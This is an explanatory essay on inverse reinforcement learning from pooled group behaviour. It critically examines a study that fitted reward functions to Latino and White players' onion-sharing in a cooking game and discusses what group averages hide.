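# Learning one reward function from a whole cultural group: what the average captures and what it loses

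## How a reward function is learned from a group's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people value from what they do. These methods start with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the situations a person met and the actions they took. From these they infer a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. Engineers can then train an artificial agent to maximize that reward over time. If the inference went well, the agent behaves much as the demonstrators did.

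Demonstrations often come from many people. The usual procedure combines them into one data set and fits a single reward function, the pooled reward. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Lia and colleagues, 2023) proposed that an AI agent could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes", and tried this on Latino and White players of a cooking game. Whether a reward pooled from people who share a culture can be described as that culture's values depends on what the fitting procedure keeps of each person's behaviour.

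### From choices to a reward

A driver has two routes to work. One is four minutes faster, and the other avoids a left turn across heavy traffic. An observer who sees the driver take the slower route day after day can conclude that the driver values avoiding the turn more than saving four minutes. The observer can write this preference as a reward function that subtracts one point for each minute and more than four points for the turn.

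Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the same inference from the trips of 25 taxi drivers, recorded around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. They described each trip by 22 counts, such as miles on interstate roads and number of hard left turns, and learned a weight for each count.

Behaviour never fully determines the reward function. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more troublesome case, in which two reward functions can agree wherever the demonstrators went but make different actions optimal in situations that no demonstrator met.

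People are also inconsistent. IRL usually handles this with the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. For someone at lunch with a spare sandwich, who can share it or keep it, the model reduces to

P(share) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

where r is the reward for sharing minus the reward for keeping. At r = 0 the person shares half the time, at r = 1 about 73 per cent of the time, at r = 2 about 88 per cent. The inference reads the curve backwards: someone who shares three times out of four has r = ln 3, or about 1.1.

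*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential from the modest assumption that a person settles for choices that are good enough, falling short of the best by some fixed amount on average. Of all the choice patterns that fit this assumption, the exponential is the one that adds no others. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that the model is convenient but object that people often depart from the best option in systematic ways, as when the wording of a choice changes the answer. If someone keeps the sandwich because they failed to notice a hungry colleague, the formula rates them as less generous. More data does not correct this error. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that if a model cannot explain behaviour when the researcher already knows the reward, it cannot recover the correct reward from behaviour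 alone.

The general formula also includes a number, β, that multiplies every value and so sets how consistently a person picks the better option. Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers methods that learn rewards from people's judgements of a system's behaviour, notes that β can't be estimated unless some reward is known in advance. The r in the sandwich formula therefore combines β with the person's concern for the colleague. An r of 2.2 rather than 1.1 may mean twice as much concern, or the same concern acted on more consistently.

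Group data add a further ambiguity. Suppose a hundred colleagues each face the choice once and 75 of them share. The data fit perfectly if everyone has an r of 1.1, which gives each person a 75 per cent chance of sharing. They fit equally well if 75 people would always share and 25 never would. A researcher can distinguish the two cases only by observing repeated choices by the same people. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had derived choice probabilities from a population of the second kind, where tastes differ and self-interest leads some people to one option and others to another.

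### Fitting the reward

A drive across town is a long series of choices. Maximum-entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, applies the exponential rule to whole paths, so the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The method then fits the reward function iteratively.

1. Guess a reward, for instance zero for everything.
2. Compute the behaviour that this reward produces under the exponential rule, and from it the average number of visits to each situation.
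3. Compare these with the demonstrators' average visits.
4. Raise the reward for whatever the demonstrators visited more than predicted, lower it for whatever they visited less, and return to step 2 until the gap closes.

The office with 75 sharers is a simple example of the loop. At r = 0 the predicted sharing rate is 50 per cent and the observed rate is 75, a gap of 0.25. Adding the gap to r raises the prediction to 56 per cent, and the next round raises it to 61. The steps shrink as the gap shrinks, and r settles at 1.1. In longer tasks, many patterns of behaviour would match the demonstrators' averages. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so that it adds no preference that the averages do not require.

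Pooling a group's data has most of its effect in step 3. In the basic version, where the reward of a path is a weighted sum of its feature counts, the update is the average count over all demonstrations minus the count expected under the current reward. The recorded behaviour affects the update only through these averages, so two groups with the same averages on the same trips get the same pooled reward, even if one consists of near-identical people and the other of two opposed camps. The average is taken over demonstrations, not people, so a driver with 1,000 trips has ten times the influence of a driver with 100 unless the designer corrects for it.

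If an agent's feature averages match the demonstrator's, it performs as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, provided that reward is a weighted sum of those features. The designer doesn't need to find the right weights. This guarantee is weaker when demonstrations from a group are pooled. Under one member's reward, the agent scores the average of the group's demonstrations, which is what that member would get on average by replacing their own behaviour with a demonstration drawn at random from the data set.

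### Averaging behaviour, averaging rewards

"The group's average reward" can refer to quite different calculations. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues pooled the demonstrations and fitted one reward, which they called the drivers' "collective utility function". In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) write that when the demonstrators differ, standard IRL yields "an averaged policy" (a policy is a rule for acting).

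A researcher could instead fit a reward to each person and then average the results. This mean generally differs from the pooled reward, because the curve that links reward to choice is not a straight line. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out a theorem from the economist John Harsanyi that supports averaging: if every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. But the theorem takes the individual utilities as given, so it doesn't support pooling behaviour, and estimating those utilities is the hard part. For a colleague who shared ten times out of ten, a larger r always fits slightly better, so no finite value fits best, and one such person can dominate the mean. Each fitted r also contains that person's own β, so people who choose more consistently have more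 weight in the mean.

The remaining option is to preserve the differences between members by fitting a distribution of rewards. A mixture model does this with a few types, each with its own reward and share of the members. Partial pooling estimates a reward for each person but relies more on the group when that person's data are few. Some methods split each reward into a common part and a personal part. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, give the example of tennis players, who all want to win but differ in style. Beliaev and Pedarsani use a similar sum, plus a separate β for each person, but they treat the personal part as an error about the true reward. This is sensible for a robot skill, but applied to altruism it would make the strong assumption that a less generous member misperceives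 what the group values.

A distribution of reward functions across people is also different from the distribution in Bayesian IRL, which assigns probabilities to all the reward functions compatible with the demonstrations. The Bayesian distribution measures uncertainty about a single reward function and narrows as data accumulate, but more data does not reduce disagreement between people.

### Why designers pool anyway

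The most common reason for learning one reward for a whole group is a shortage of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) calls learning a separate reward for each expert "data inefficient". Sorting people into clusters reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because each reward is learned from only part of the demonstrations, which leaves more possible rewards that fit them (*Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, 2022). Clustering can still work with little data. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, clustered 53 demonstrations from students using a tutoring program, and the resulting models predicted the students' decisions better than the alternatives tested.

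Deployment and privacy both favour a single shared reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports on rewards learned from 110 million training routes, with the users' identities removed. Because the reward of a road segment is the same for every user, engineers can compute it once, store it, and answer every request with a fast search. Engineers also cannot learn a personal reward if nothing links one person's trips together. For driving worldwide, the best route under the learned reward, without using information about the individual driver, matched the driver's actual route exactly in about 50 per cent of test trips, against 43 per cent for a hand-tuned rule. The mismatches on the other trips could reflect unusual tastes, faulty map data or chance, and the match rate alone does not distinguish between them. The researchers also fitted a separate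 reward for each region, and found that a region's reward did worse when they applied it elsewhere. They left personal rewards to future work.

Averaging over many demonstrations reduces the effect of random mistakes, such as a driver occasionally missing an exit, because the sampling error of an average shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of demonstrations. But averaging also removes lasting differences between two drivers, and more data then makes the average more precise without bringing it closer to either driver. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) confirms that standard methods still treat deviations from the fitted reward as uniform random noise.

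Sometimes the differences are too large for that. *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2019) describes an earlier study in which pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from a single flight and ignore the rest.

Economists had faced this problem long before. McFadden's Nobel lecture, *Economic Choices* (2000), describes how they used to explain a whole market as the behaviour of one scaled-up "representative agent". His own team modelled individual travellers, and before the San Francisco Bay Area's BART railway opened, it forecast that 6.3 per cent of work trips would go by BART. The official forecast, based loosely on flows between zones, was about 15 per cent. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. This is not a clean test of aggregation, because McFadden says that boosterism had inflated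 the official forecast and that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons. His criticism of the zone models still holds: adding up the trips lost the link between each person's circumstances and choice.

### What "the group's values" might mean

In the office example, colleagues give away three spare sandwiches in four. A group's values can mean this average behaviour, the values that most members hold, or the rule that members expect one another to follow. If everyone shares three times in four, r = 1.1 describes them all, but if 75 colleagues always share and 25 never do, the typical member is far more generous than r = 1.1 suggests. Everyone in the office, including those who keep their sandwiches, may also think that people ought to offer one to a colleague who forgot lunch, and expect others to do so. The sharing rate could be 75 per cent with or without that rule.

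Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that applied alignment methods typically add up preferences across people and confuse judgements about what a particular norm requires with what people prefer all things considered. The "codes" that Oliveira and colleagues want an agent to acquire sound like rules that members expect one another to follow, whereas maximum-entropy IRL is designed to match the group's mean behaviour. The question for any pooled reward is therefore whether it reflects only that mean behaviour, or also the values of most members or the rule they hold one another to.

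## Latino and White players of a cooking game: what the agents learned

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tested the proposal with 300 players of a simplified video game. They fitted one pooled reward to the Latino players and another to the White players, then placed agents that maximize these rewards in situations the players had never faced.

The researchers expected the two groups to differ. Earlier psychology research describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist, tending to put group harmony and other people's welfare ahead of personal gain, and Whites as more individualistic. Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, reports that two of the co-authors, Andrew Meltzoff and Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, had found signs of altruism in children as young as 19 months, and unusual generosity in children raised in Latino American culture.

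### The kitchen

The participants were adults living in the US, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. They played a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial game in which cooks fill orders within a time limit. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and delivers it. Each soup earns the chef who delivers it 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds.

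The kitchen is deliberately unfair, with onions close to the stove for the chef on the left and much further away for the chef on the right. In Round 1, every participant played on the left and a bot played on the right, though participants did not know it was a bot. Whenever the bot passed the small bridge between the two halves empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared there as a call for help. The participant could respond by leaving an onion on the bridge. This took time, so it meant fewer soups and points, but it did not reduce the participant's pay, because the researchers paid people for taking part and not for soups.

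Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, or about one for every four soups, while White players shared 0.14, or about one for every seven. A gap of this size would rarely arise by chance (P < 0.001), although individual players varied widely within both groups. The participants then played two more rounds, but the agents learned only from the first.

### From onions to four reward functions

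The researchers cut the recordings of Round 1 into short traces, each starting when a player picks up an onion and ending when the player drops it in the pot or on the bridge. They left out fetching bowls and delivering soups because they assumed that what people do while holding an onion best shows the difference between the groups. They also deleted the moments when a player stood still, so a player who hesitated before helping looks the same as one who helped at once.

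This left 2,958 traces. The researchers labelled the 476 that ended at the bridge "altruistic" and sorted the traces into four training sets: Latino, White, altruistic and non-altruistic. The last two are not divided by culture and serve as reference points for an agent that shares every onion and one that shares none.

The reward function does not receive the picture on the screen. It receives 18 numbers that the researchers chose by hand and adjusted in the light of training results:

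- six for the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove
- four for the direction the chef is facing
- four for whether the chef is on one of the squares along the shortest path to the stove, onion in hand
- four yes-or-no answers: is there an onion on the bridge, are there onions in the pot, does the chef have an onion, does the other chef have one?

The list has a feature for heading to the stove with an onion, but no matching feature for heading to the bridge.

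A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into a single reward. It has one hidden layer of 200 units and about 4,000 adjustable weights. The training method comes from Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and it follows the same loop as the basic maximum-entropy method. In each round the program trains an agent by trial and error to maximize the current reward, then changes the reward of each situation in proportion to

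μ_D − E[μ]

where μ_D is the demonstrators' average number of visits and E[μ] is the agent's. The program passes the difference back through the network and adjusts the weights, which also changes the reward of other situations with similar features.

The group average enters through μ_D, which for the Latino agent (the one trained on Latino players' traces) is calculated over all of those traces. A neural network can represent more complicated rewards than a weighted sum can, but μ_D still doesn't record which player did what. Wulfmeier and colleagues designed the method for "a singular expert". In their tests, they generated the demonstrations from one known reward and made 30 per cent of the actions random, so every departure from the best path was noise. In the cooking game, some departures distinguish players who help from players who don't, but the update treats these departures the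 same way as noise.

The average in μ_D also differs from the group means of 0.24 and 0.14 because it is taken over onions rather than people. The published totals are hard to reconcile with those means, and Oliveira and colleagues do not explain the difference. The 2,482 onions that went into pots could have made at most 827 soups, so the players as a whole shared at least 0.58 onions per soup (476 divided by 827), more than twice either group's mean. Players who shared onions but delivered no soup may account for some of the gap, since their onions count as traces but their ratio of onions to soups is undefined. The paper also does not break down the traces by group, so a reader cannot work out the sharing rate that each agent had to match.

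### The sharing ratio

To compare the four reward functions, the researchers took paths from the human traces, some ending at the bridge and some at the pot, and calculated how much reward each function assigns to them. They rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over the steps of each path. The sharing ratio is then

SR = average reward per step on the sharing path / average reward per step on the cooking path

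In an invented example, a reward function gives the four steps of a sharing path 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.45. It gives the five steps of a cooking path 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which average 0.6. The sharing ratio is the first average divided by the second, or 0.75. Even the non-altruistic agent scores above zero, because both paths include situations that its function rewards, such as having an onion.

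As expected, the fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino agent, the White agent and the non-altruistic agent. Both groups' reward functions give a high value to onions in the pot, which is the point of the game. The Latino function gives a higher value than the White function to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having an onion.

The sharing ratio compares rewards, not numbers of onions. The University of Washington said in a news release that the Latino agent "gave away more onions than the other agent", but Oliveira and colleagues report no such count in their paper. Their supplement shows example paths, one in which the Latino agent puts an onion on the bridge and one in which the White agent takes an onion to its own pot. These examples show what each agent can do, but not how often it does so.

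The researchers first tested generalization by placing the agents in six new kitchens without further training. They changed the chef's starting position, the onion store and the counters. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. The Latino agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three where sharing took fewer steps. Part of that pattern may come from the formula, which divides by the number of steps, so the reward at the bridge makes up more of the average on a shorter path.

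A reward that depended on the exact squares of the first kitchen would probably have failed here, so the test shows that the learned rewards still work when the floor plan changes. It is weaker evidence about the groups, because all six comparisons evaluate the same two reward functions and so are not six independent confirmations that Latino players value sharing more.

### The donation game

The second test used money instead of onions. At each of 100 time steps, an agent decides whether to keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the poorer one with 2. At every step, each spends 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, and the poorer one receives 2.

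These numbers make the choice hard. Expenses average 1.2 units per step. The first agent earns about 1.25 per step and roughly breaks even, while the second earns about 0.25 and will soon run out of money without help.

None of the 18 kitchen features involves money, so the researchers matched the features to the new game by hand. They treated onions as one example of a resource, so "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the values learned in the kitchen, changing only the scale so that having the resource oneself is worth 1.

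| Agent | Other agent has the resource | I have the resource | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| White | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Latino | 0.27 | 1 | 14% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the values, of how likely an agent can be to need a unit later and still gain by donating it. The researchers added a penalty of 1 for running out of money, so an agent that runs out one step sooner because of a donation loses 2 points, the penalty plus the reward of 1 for having money. A donation that keeps the other agent from running out for one step earns the Latino agent 0.27 points. Donating therefore benefits the Latino agent if its chance of needing that unit later is below 0.27 / 2, or about 14 per cent. For the White agent, the limit is 4 per cent.

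The agents learned their strategies over 100,000 practice episodes. In the test afterward, the Latino agent donated more often than the White agent. Both tended to donate when their own balance was high and the other agent's was low. The Latino agent still donated more often than the White agent when Oliveira and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes and when they changed the odds of a large expense.

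This sounds like strong evidence that the agents carried a value from one setting to another. But the order of the result follows almost entirely from the table. Let U be the reward an agent expects from its own finances, including the penalty, and V the time it expects the other agent to have money. The Latino agent maximizes U + 0.27V and the White agent maximizes U + 0.08V. Each does at least as well by its own measure as it would with the other's strategy:

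U_L + 0.27V_L ≥ U_W + 0.27V_W

U_W + 0.08V_W ≥ U_L + 0.08V_L

Adding the two inequalities and simplifying gives 0.19(V_L − V_W) ≥ 0. Barring training errors, the Latino agent must therefore keep the other agent solvent for at least as long as the White agent does, which it can do only by donating. Changing the episode length or the expenses cannot reverse this. The test shows that the procedure runs and produces sensible behaviour, but the opposite result was hardly possible once the researchers had entered 0.27 and 0.08.

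The matching of features is also open to question. In the kitchen list, "agent has onion" sounds closer to "I have the resource" than "onions in pot" does, because an onion in the pot is closer to progress towards a soup. A different match could have changed both the exchange rate between self and other and the amount donated.

"Other agent has onion" is also a problem, because a trace ends when the player drops the onion, before the bot can pick it up. Any onion the bot holds during a trace must therefore be one it got earlier, from its own store or from a previous gift. If the training followed the paper's definition of a trace, the 0.27 is a less direct sign of concern for the other chef than its label suggests. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the association by hand and that hand-crafted features can introduce bias. They leave learning features that work across tasks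 to future research.

### A reward instead of a copy

Oliveira and colleagues accept that a simpler program, trained to predict what a typical Latino or White player would do next, would also reproduce each group's average behaviour. They argue that a learned reward function is more useful because it applies wherever the same features recur, even where there is no behaviour to copy. They add that people can inspect it. If an agent starts to behave badly, its operators can look up the value it assigns to "other agent has onion", which is much harder in a model with billions of parameters.

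The argument about transfer is reasonable, and the new kitchens are the right kind of test for it, but the paper doesn't report how a copying program performs in them. Several of the 18 features describe position relative to the stove or the bridge, and a copying program that used the same features might also have worked on a new floor plan. The donation game separates the approaches more clearly, since a program that has learned only to carry onions is no use there, though this advantage depends on someone matching the features correctly.

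In both their 2023 preprint and the journal version, Oliveira and colleagues propose that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in, as a child does. They called a universal moral code for AI "difficult or even impossible" in the preprint and "challenging" in the journal version. In the University of Washington release, Meltzoff says that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'", meaning that children watch how the people around them act and absorb it. In the same release, senior author Rajesh Rao suggests that a company could tune a model to a specific culture's values before deploying it there.

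The agents resembled children in that whatever they learned about sharing came from what people did, though nobody told the agents that sharing was good. But a child sees the same people at meals, in quarrels and at funerals, and those people react to what the child does. The agents received a fixed file of onion deliveries from one minute of play per person. The paper's account of human learning also includes finding out the penalty for deviating from a norm, and in Round 1 a player who kept every onion faced no such penalty.

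Oliveira and colleagues point out that an agent that learns a community's behaviour will also learn its prejudices, and they suggest filters to block discriminatory or unlawful conduct. Someone still has to decide what the filters block, and the pooled reward is no help because it captures common prejudices in the same way as common kindnesses.

San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), a news release about the study, says that culturally attuned AI should recognize context and stay flexible rather than categorize individuals or reinforce stereotypes. The experiment does not yet offer a way to do this, because it fits one reward to everyone who chose the same ethnic label, and the resulting agent does not represent differences among those people.

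### From 0.24 and 0.14 to 0.27 and 0.08

The agents differ in the same direction as the players. Latino players shared more onions than White players, and the reward function fitted to them gives a higher reward when the other chef has an onion. This supports the abstract's claim that an agent can acquire altruistic characteristics "reflective of that group's average behavior", at least for which group shares more.

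The players' sharing differs between the two groups by a factor of 1.7 (0.24 against 0.14 onions per soup), while the learned rewards differ by a factor of 3.4 (0.27 against 0.08). These factors need not match, because onions per soup and reward values are on different scales. In the noisy-choice model, the relationship between them depends on the consistency parameter, β. If each onion is treated as a single choice between the pot, worth 1, and the other chef, worth 0.27 or 0.08, the odds of sharing differ between the two agents by a factor of exp(0.19β). That factor is 1.2 when β is 1 and 6.7 when β is 10. A β of about 2.8 would reproduce the players' factor of 1.7, but the published results don't establish the value of β.

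So the table doesn't show that Latino players care 3.4 times as much about others as White players do, or that they value another person's onion at 27 per cent of their own. A simple calibration would be to have the two agents play in the original kitchen and compare the number of onions they share per soup with the number the players shared. During training the researchers checked how far the agents' paths departed from the players' paths, but that tests movement in general rather than sharing specifically. The 0.27 and 0.08 also have no reported margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much they would change with a different 300 people.

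Even a well-calibrated value could have more than one meaning. A player may leave an onion on the bridge out of concern for the other chef, or to make the exclamation mark go away. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem with a model in which a person's total reward, when two people interact, is

own reward + λ × the other person's reward

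where λ is the person's altruism, negative for someone who enjoys another's loss. They prove that watching people in a single group generally leaves their own rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows each person's λ. The ambiguity shrinks to a constant when the observer sees everyone in at least two groups where the others behave differently enough. In Round 1 of the onion experiment, every player faced the same bot in the same kitchen.

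Villin and Dimitrakakis also tested their method in a kitchen, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs and whose altruism ranged from slightly antisocial to neutral. The method produced agents that closely matched the correct behaviour at any chosen level of altruism, using the chefs' demonstrations alone. They could check this because they had set the chefs' rewards and altruism. Nobody knows the true rewards or altruism of human players, so the nearest substitute is to test whether the learned reward predicts what people from the same group do in another setting.

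No humans played the donation game, so that check is missing. Oliveira and colleagues recommend running it with Latino and White participants, and say that if people's donations do not match the agents' predictions, the AI is "culturally misaligned". They say a mismatch could come from relying on one narrow task, and mention that Maasai men played a trust game differently when researchers framed it as a local custom of giving.

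Players in the kitchen game lost only points when they helped, and the researchers suggest that the lack of a payout for soups may also have widened the difference between the groups. If people had to donate their own savings, the gap might be smaller than the one between 0.27 and 0.08, or there might be no gap at all.

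## How much the two group averages leave out

Each agent in the cooking game learned from the average behaviour of a group, but many players behaved quite unlike their group's average. Oliveira and colleagues published enough figures to estimate how much of this variation the averages leave out. The standard deviation in the table measures how far players typically were from their group's mean in Round 1.

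| | Latino players | White players |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 110 | 190 |
| Mean onions shared per soup | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Women | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| Politics: left / centre / right | 54.6 / 20.9 / 24.5% | 42.6 / 41.1 / 16.3% |

### The typical player

Some Latino players must have shared more than twice their group's mean of 0.24 onions per soup. Since nobody can share fewer than zero onions, a symmetric spread around that mean would have put the most generous player at 0.48 or less, and the standard deviation could not have exceeded 0.24. The actual standard deviation is 0.28. The White distribution is even more lopsided, with a standard deviation one and a half times its mean.

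In a distribution like this, the mean is a poor description of a typical player. For example, the published figures would fit if 58 per cent of Latino players shared nothing and the other 42 per cent shared 0.57 onions per soup, while 69 per cent of White players shared nothing and 31 per cent shared 0.45. Most players in both groups would then share nothing, and nobody would share their group's mean amount. Other distributions fit equally well, and only a histogram of the players could show which is closest to the truth. Without one, Oliveira and colleagues are too quick to treat a group's "average behavior" as "culturally-typical behaviors and values" in their abstract.

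Some of the spread is probably chance. On average, players put enough onions in their pots for fewer than three soups each. For someone who delivers three soups, leaving a single onion on the bridge raises the score from 0 to 0.33, which is higher than either group's mean. The same person might well share one onion more or less in another minute of play. Anyone could roughly estimate this noise from the public data, because players who received no help in Round 2 returned to the same side of the same kitchen in Round 3. If their scores in Rounds 1 and 3 were closely correlated, most of the spread would reflect lasting differences between people.

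### What the group label explains

The researchers compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which sets the variation between group means against the variation within groups. The result was F = 11.81. With 300 players and two groups, there are 298 degrees of freedom within groups, and the share of all variation in sharing that the label accounts for is

F / (F + 298) = 11.81 / 309.81 ≈ 0.04

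or about 4 per cent. (This is a calculation from the published F, not a figure from the paper.)

Guessing that every player shared the overall mean, about 0.18 onions per soup, gives a typical error of 0.242. Guessing each group's mean instead, 0.24 for Latino players and 0.14 for White players, reduces the typical error to 0.237.

This is compatible with the very small reported P value. A P value measures how surprising a gap would be if the groups did not differ, and with enough players even a tiny gap becomes surprising. The means and standard deviations give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.16 for the gap of 0.10. So the groups in this sample very probably differ, though by an uncertain amount.

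Oliveira and colleagues' 2023 preprint also reports the gap as Cohen's d = 0.40, which means the average Latino player was 0.4 standard deviations above the average White player. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If both groups followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino player would share more than a randomly chosen White player in about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. The real distributions are skewed and may include many players tied at zero, so the 61 per cent is only a rough guide.

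According to a footnote in the preprint, gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8 per cent of the variance in altruistic behaviour. The other 92 per cent is some mixture of chance and differences between people that a linear model of these four characteristics does not capture. The group labels are also broad. "Latino" here means anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there.

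### Gender and politics

Oliveira and colleagues report in an appendix that men shared about 10 per cent more than women in Round 1, an effect twice the size of the cultural one. The White group had a much higher proportion of women, so some of the gap between the groups comes from their gender mix. The appendix does not give the gender effect in onions, so it is hard to say how much. If men shared 0.1 to 0.2 more onions per soup than women, the 26-point difference in the proportion of women would account for 0.03 to 0.05 of the 0.10 gap.

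When comparing the players, the researchers controlled for age, gender and political orientation, and the Latino players still shared significantly more. But for the agents, they sorted the traces by ethnic label alone, so part of the difference between the learned rewards of 0.27 and 0.08 may reflect how many men were in each group.

The same procedure could have produced a "male agent" and a "female agent", probably with a wider gap between them. Carrying that gap into a donation game would be risky. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries. They measured altruism by asking how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros (or a local equivalent) people would donate, and how willing they were to give to good causes. Women scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men on average, and they scored higher in most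 countries. The two studies sampled different people, and answers about an imaginary windfall may not match real giving. Still, a gender gap learned from the kitchen data would probably have led to the wrong prediction that men donate more. The cultural gap might transfer better, but the kitchen data alone cannot show that it does.

Political views had a more limited effect. Among players who received help in Round 2, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than those in the centre. Among players who received no help, their views made no visible difference. The researchers say they would need 205 people in each political group to rule out effects they missed. The agents learned only from Round 1, so their rewards do not reflect this pattern.

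### One minute of being helped

In Round 2, the participants moved to the disadvantaged side of the kitchen. The researchers randomly paired half of them with a bot that left onions on the bridge and half with a bot that never did. In Round 3, the participants returned to the advantaged side. Those who had received help shared significantly more than in Round 1 (F = 26.89), and Oliveira and colleagues put the increase at "two times". Those who had received no help shared about as much as in Round 1.

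Latino players tended to share more in Round 3 too, but the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. The difference may have persisted, because half of the players had just received help, which changed their behaviour and made a cultural gap harder to detect. Either way, the result the agents learned from is clearest in the first minute, when players met a stranger who had done nothing for them yet.

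A reward function trained on Round 3 would probably have placed more value on sharing for both groups. None of the 18 features in the reward function records whether the other chef has helped before, so the agents cannot learn to return a favour. Many people would count returning favours among their values, and the players who received help acted as though they did. The pooled reward treats a player's willingness to share with an untested stranger as fixed.

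The average increase in Round 3 does not show how many people changed. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) distinguish claims about how a stimulus shifts an average from claims about how individual people respond to it, and they argue that many experimental psychologists want to find processes that describe most people. Sharing could have doubled because most players became somewhat more generous, or because a few began to give away nearly everything. Everyone played both rounds, so the researchers could count how many players shared more the second time. They could not do the same for the gap between the Latino and White groups, because each player belonged to only one group.

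### Whose onions count

The training averages over traces rather than people, so more active players have more influence on the reward. There were about ten traces per player on average, but over all three rounds about a tenth of players delivered soup or helped fewer than four times, and half did so more than ten times.

If one player carries 15 onions to the pot and shares none, and another picks up 5 and shares 2, their individual sharing rates are 0 and 40 per cent, with a mean of 20 per cent. Together they shared 2 onions out of 20, or 10 per cent, and the reward function would be fitted to this pooled rate. In the real data, pooling could bias the rate up or down, depending on whether busy players shared more or less than the others. The researchers could remove this bias by dividing the weight of each trace by the number of traces from that player.

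Onions per soup, the measure behind the group means, has a different weakness, because it mixes generosity with skill. If two players each leave one onion on the bridge, but one delivers one soup and the other delivers four, they score 1.0 and 0.25 for giving the same amount. Skill can also raise the score, since a fast player has more time to help. The reward function does not use the number of soups, but it can't separate ability from concern for others either, because a player who never worked out what the exclamation mark meant may behave the same way as one who understood it and ignored it.

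The error bars in the published results of the donation game show one standard deviation above and below the mean over 100 simulated episodes. Each episode gives the same agent, with the same fixed reward, a different run of salaries and expenses. The bars therefore measure how much the agent's donations vary with its salaries and expenses, not how much Latino or White people vary within their groups. If every Latino player had shared exactly 0.24 onions per soup, and training had produced the same reward, the bars would not change.

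### Splitting one group at random

A more direct way to judge the gap between 0.27 and 0.08 would be to find out how far apart two rewards can be when there is no cultural difference to learn. A researcher could:

1. Divide the White players at random into two halves, keeping all of a player's traces together.
2. Train a reward function on each half and record the value each assigns to the other chef having an onion.
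3. Repeat this many times with new random halves, and do the same with the Latino players.
4. Compare the gap of 0.19 between the published rewards with the gaps between random halves.

The published gap would be much better evidence of a difference between the groups if random halves almost never differed by 0.19. Frequent differences that large would mean the gap could easily have come from chance in who took part or how the neural network trained. A similar test would shuffle the ethnic labels among all 300 players, keeping the group sizes at 110 and 190, and retrain the agents each time.

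Oliveira and colleagues do not report a check of this kind, but the players' scores give some idea of what it might show. Random halves of the White group would very rarely differ by 0.10 onions per soup, the size of the cultural gap, but random halves of the Latino group would differ by that much in about one split out of sixteen. These estimates are calculated from the published standard deviations and assume that the means of the halves follow a bell curve. The Latino halves differ more because they are smaller and Latino players varied more. It is unknown whether the neural network enlarges or shrinks these chance differences. Finding out would take many training runs, though the kitchen used in them is very small.

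### Variation within and between countries

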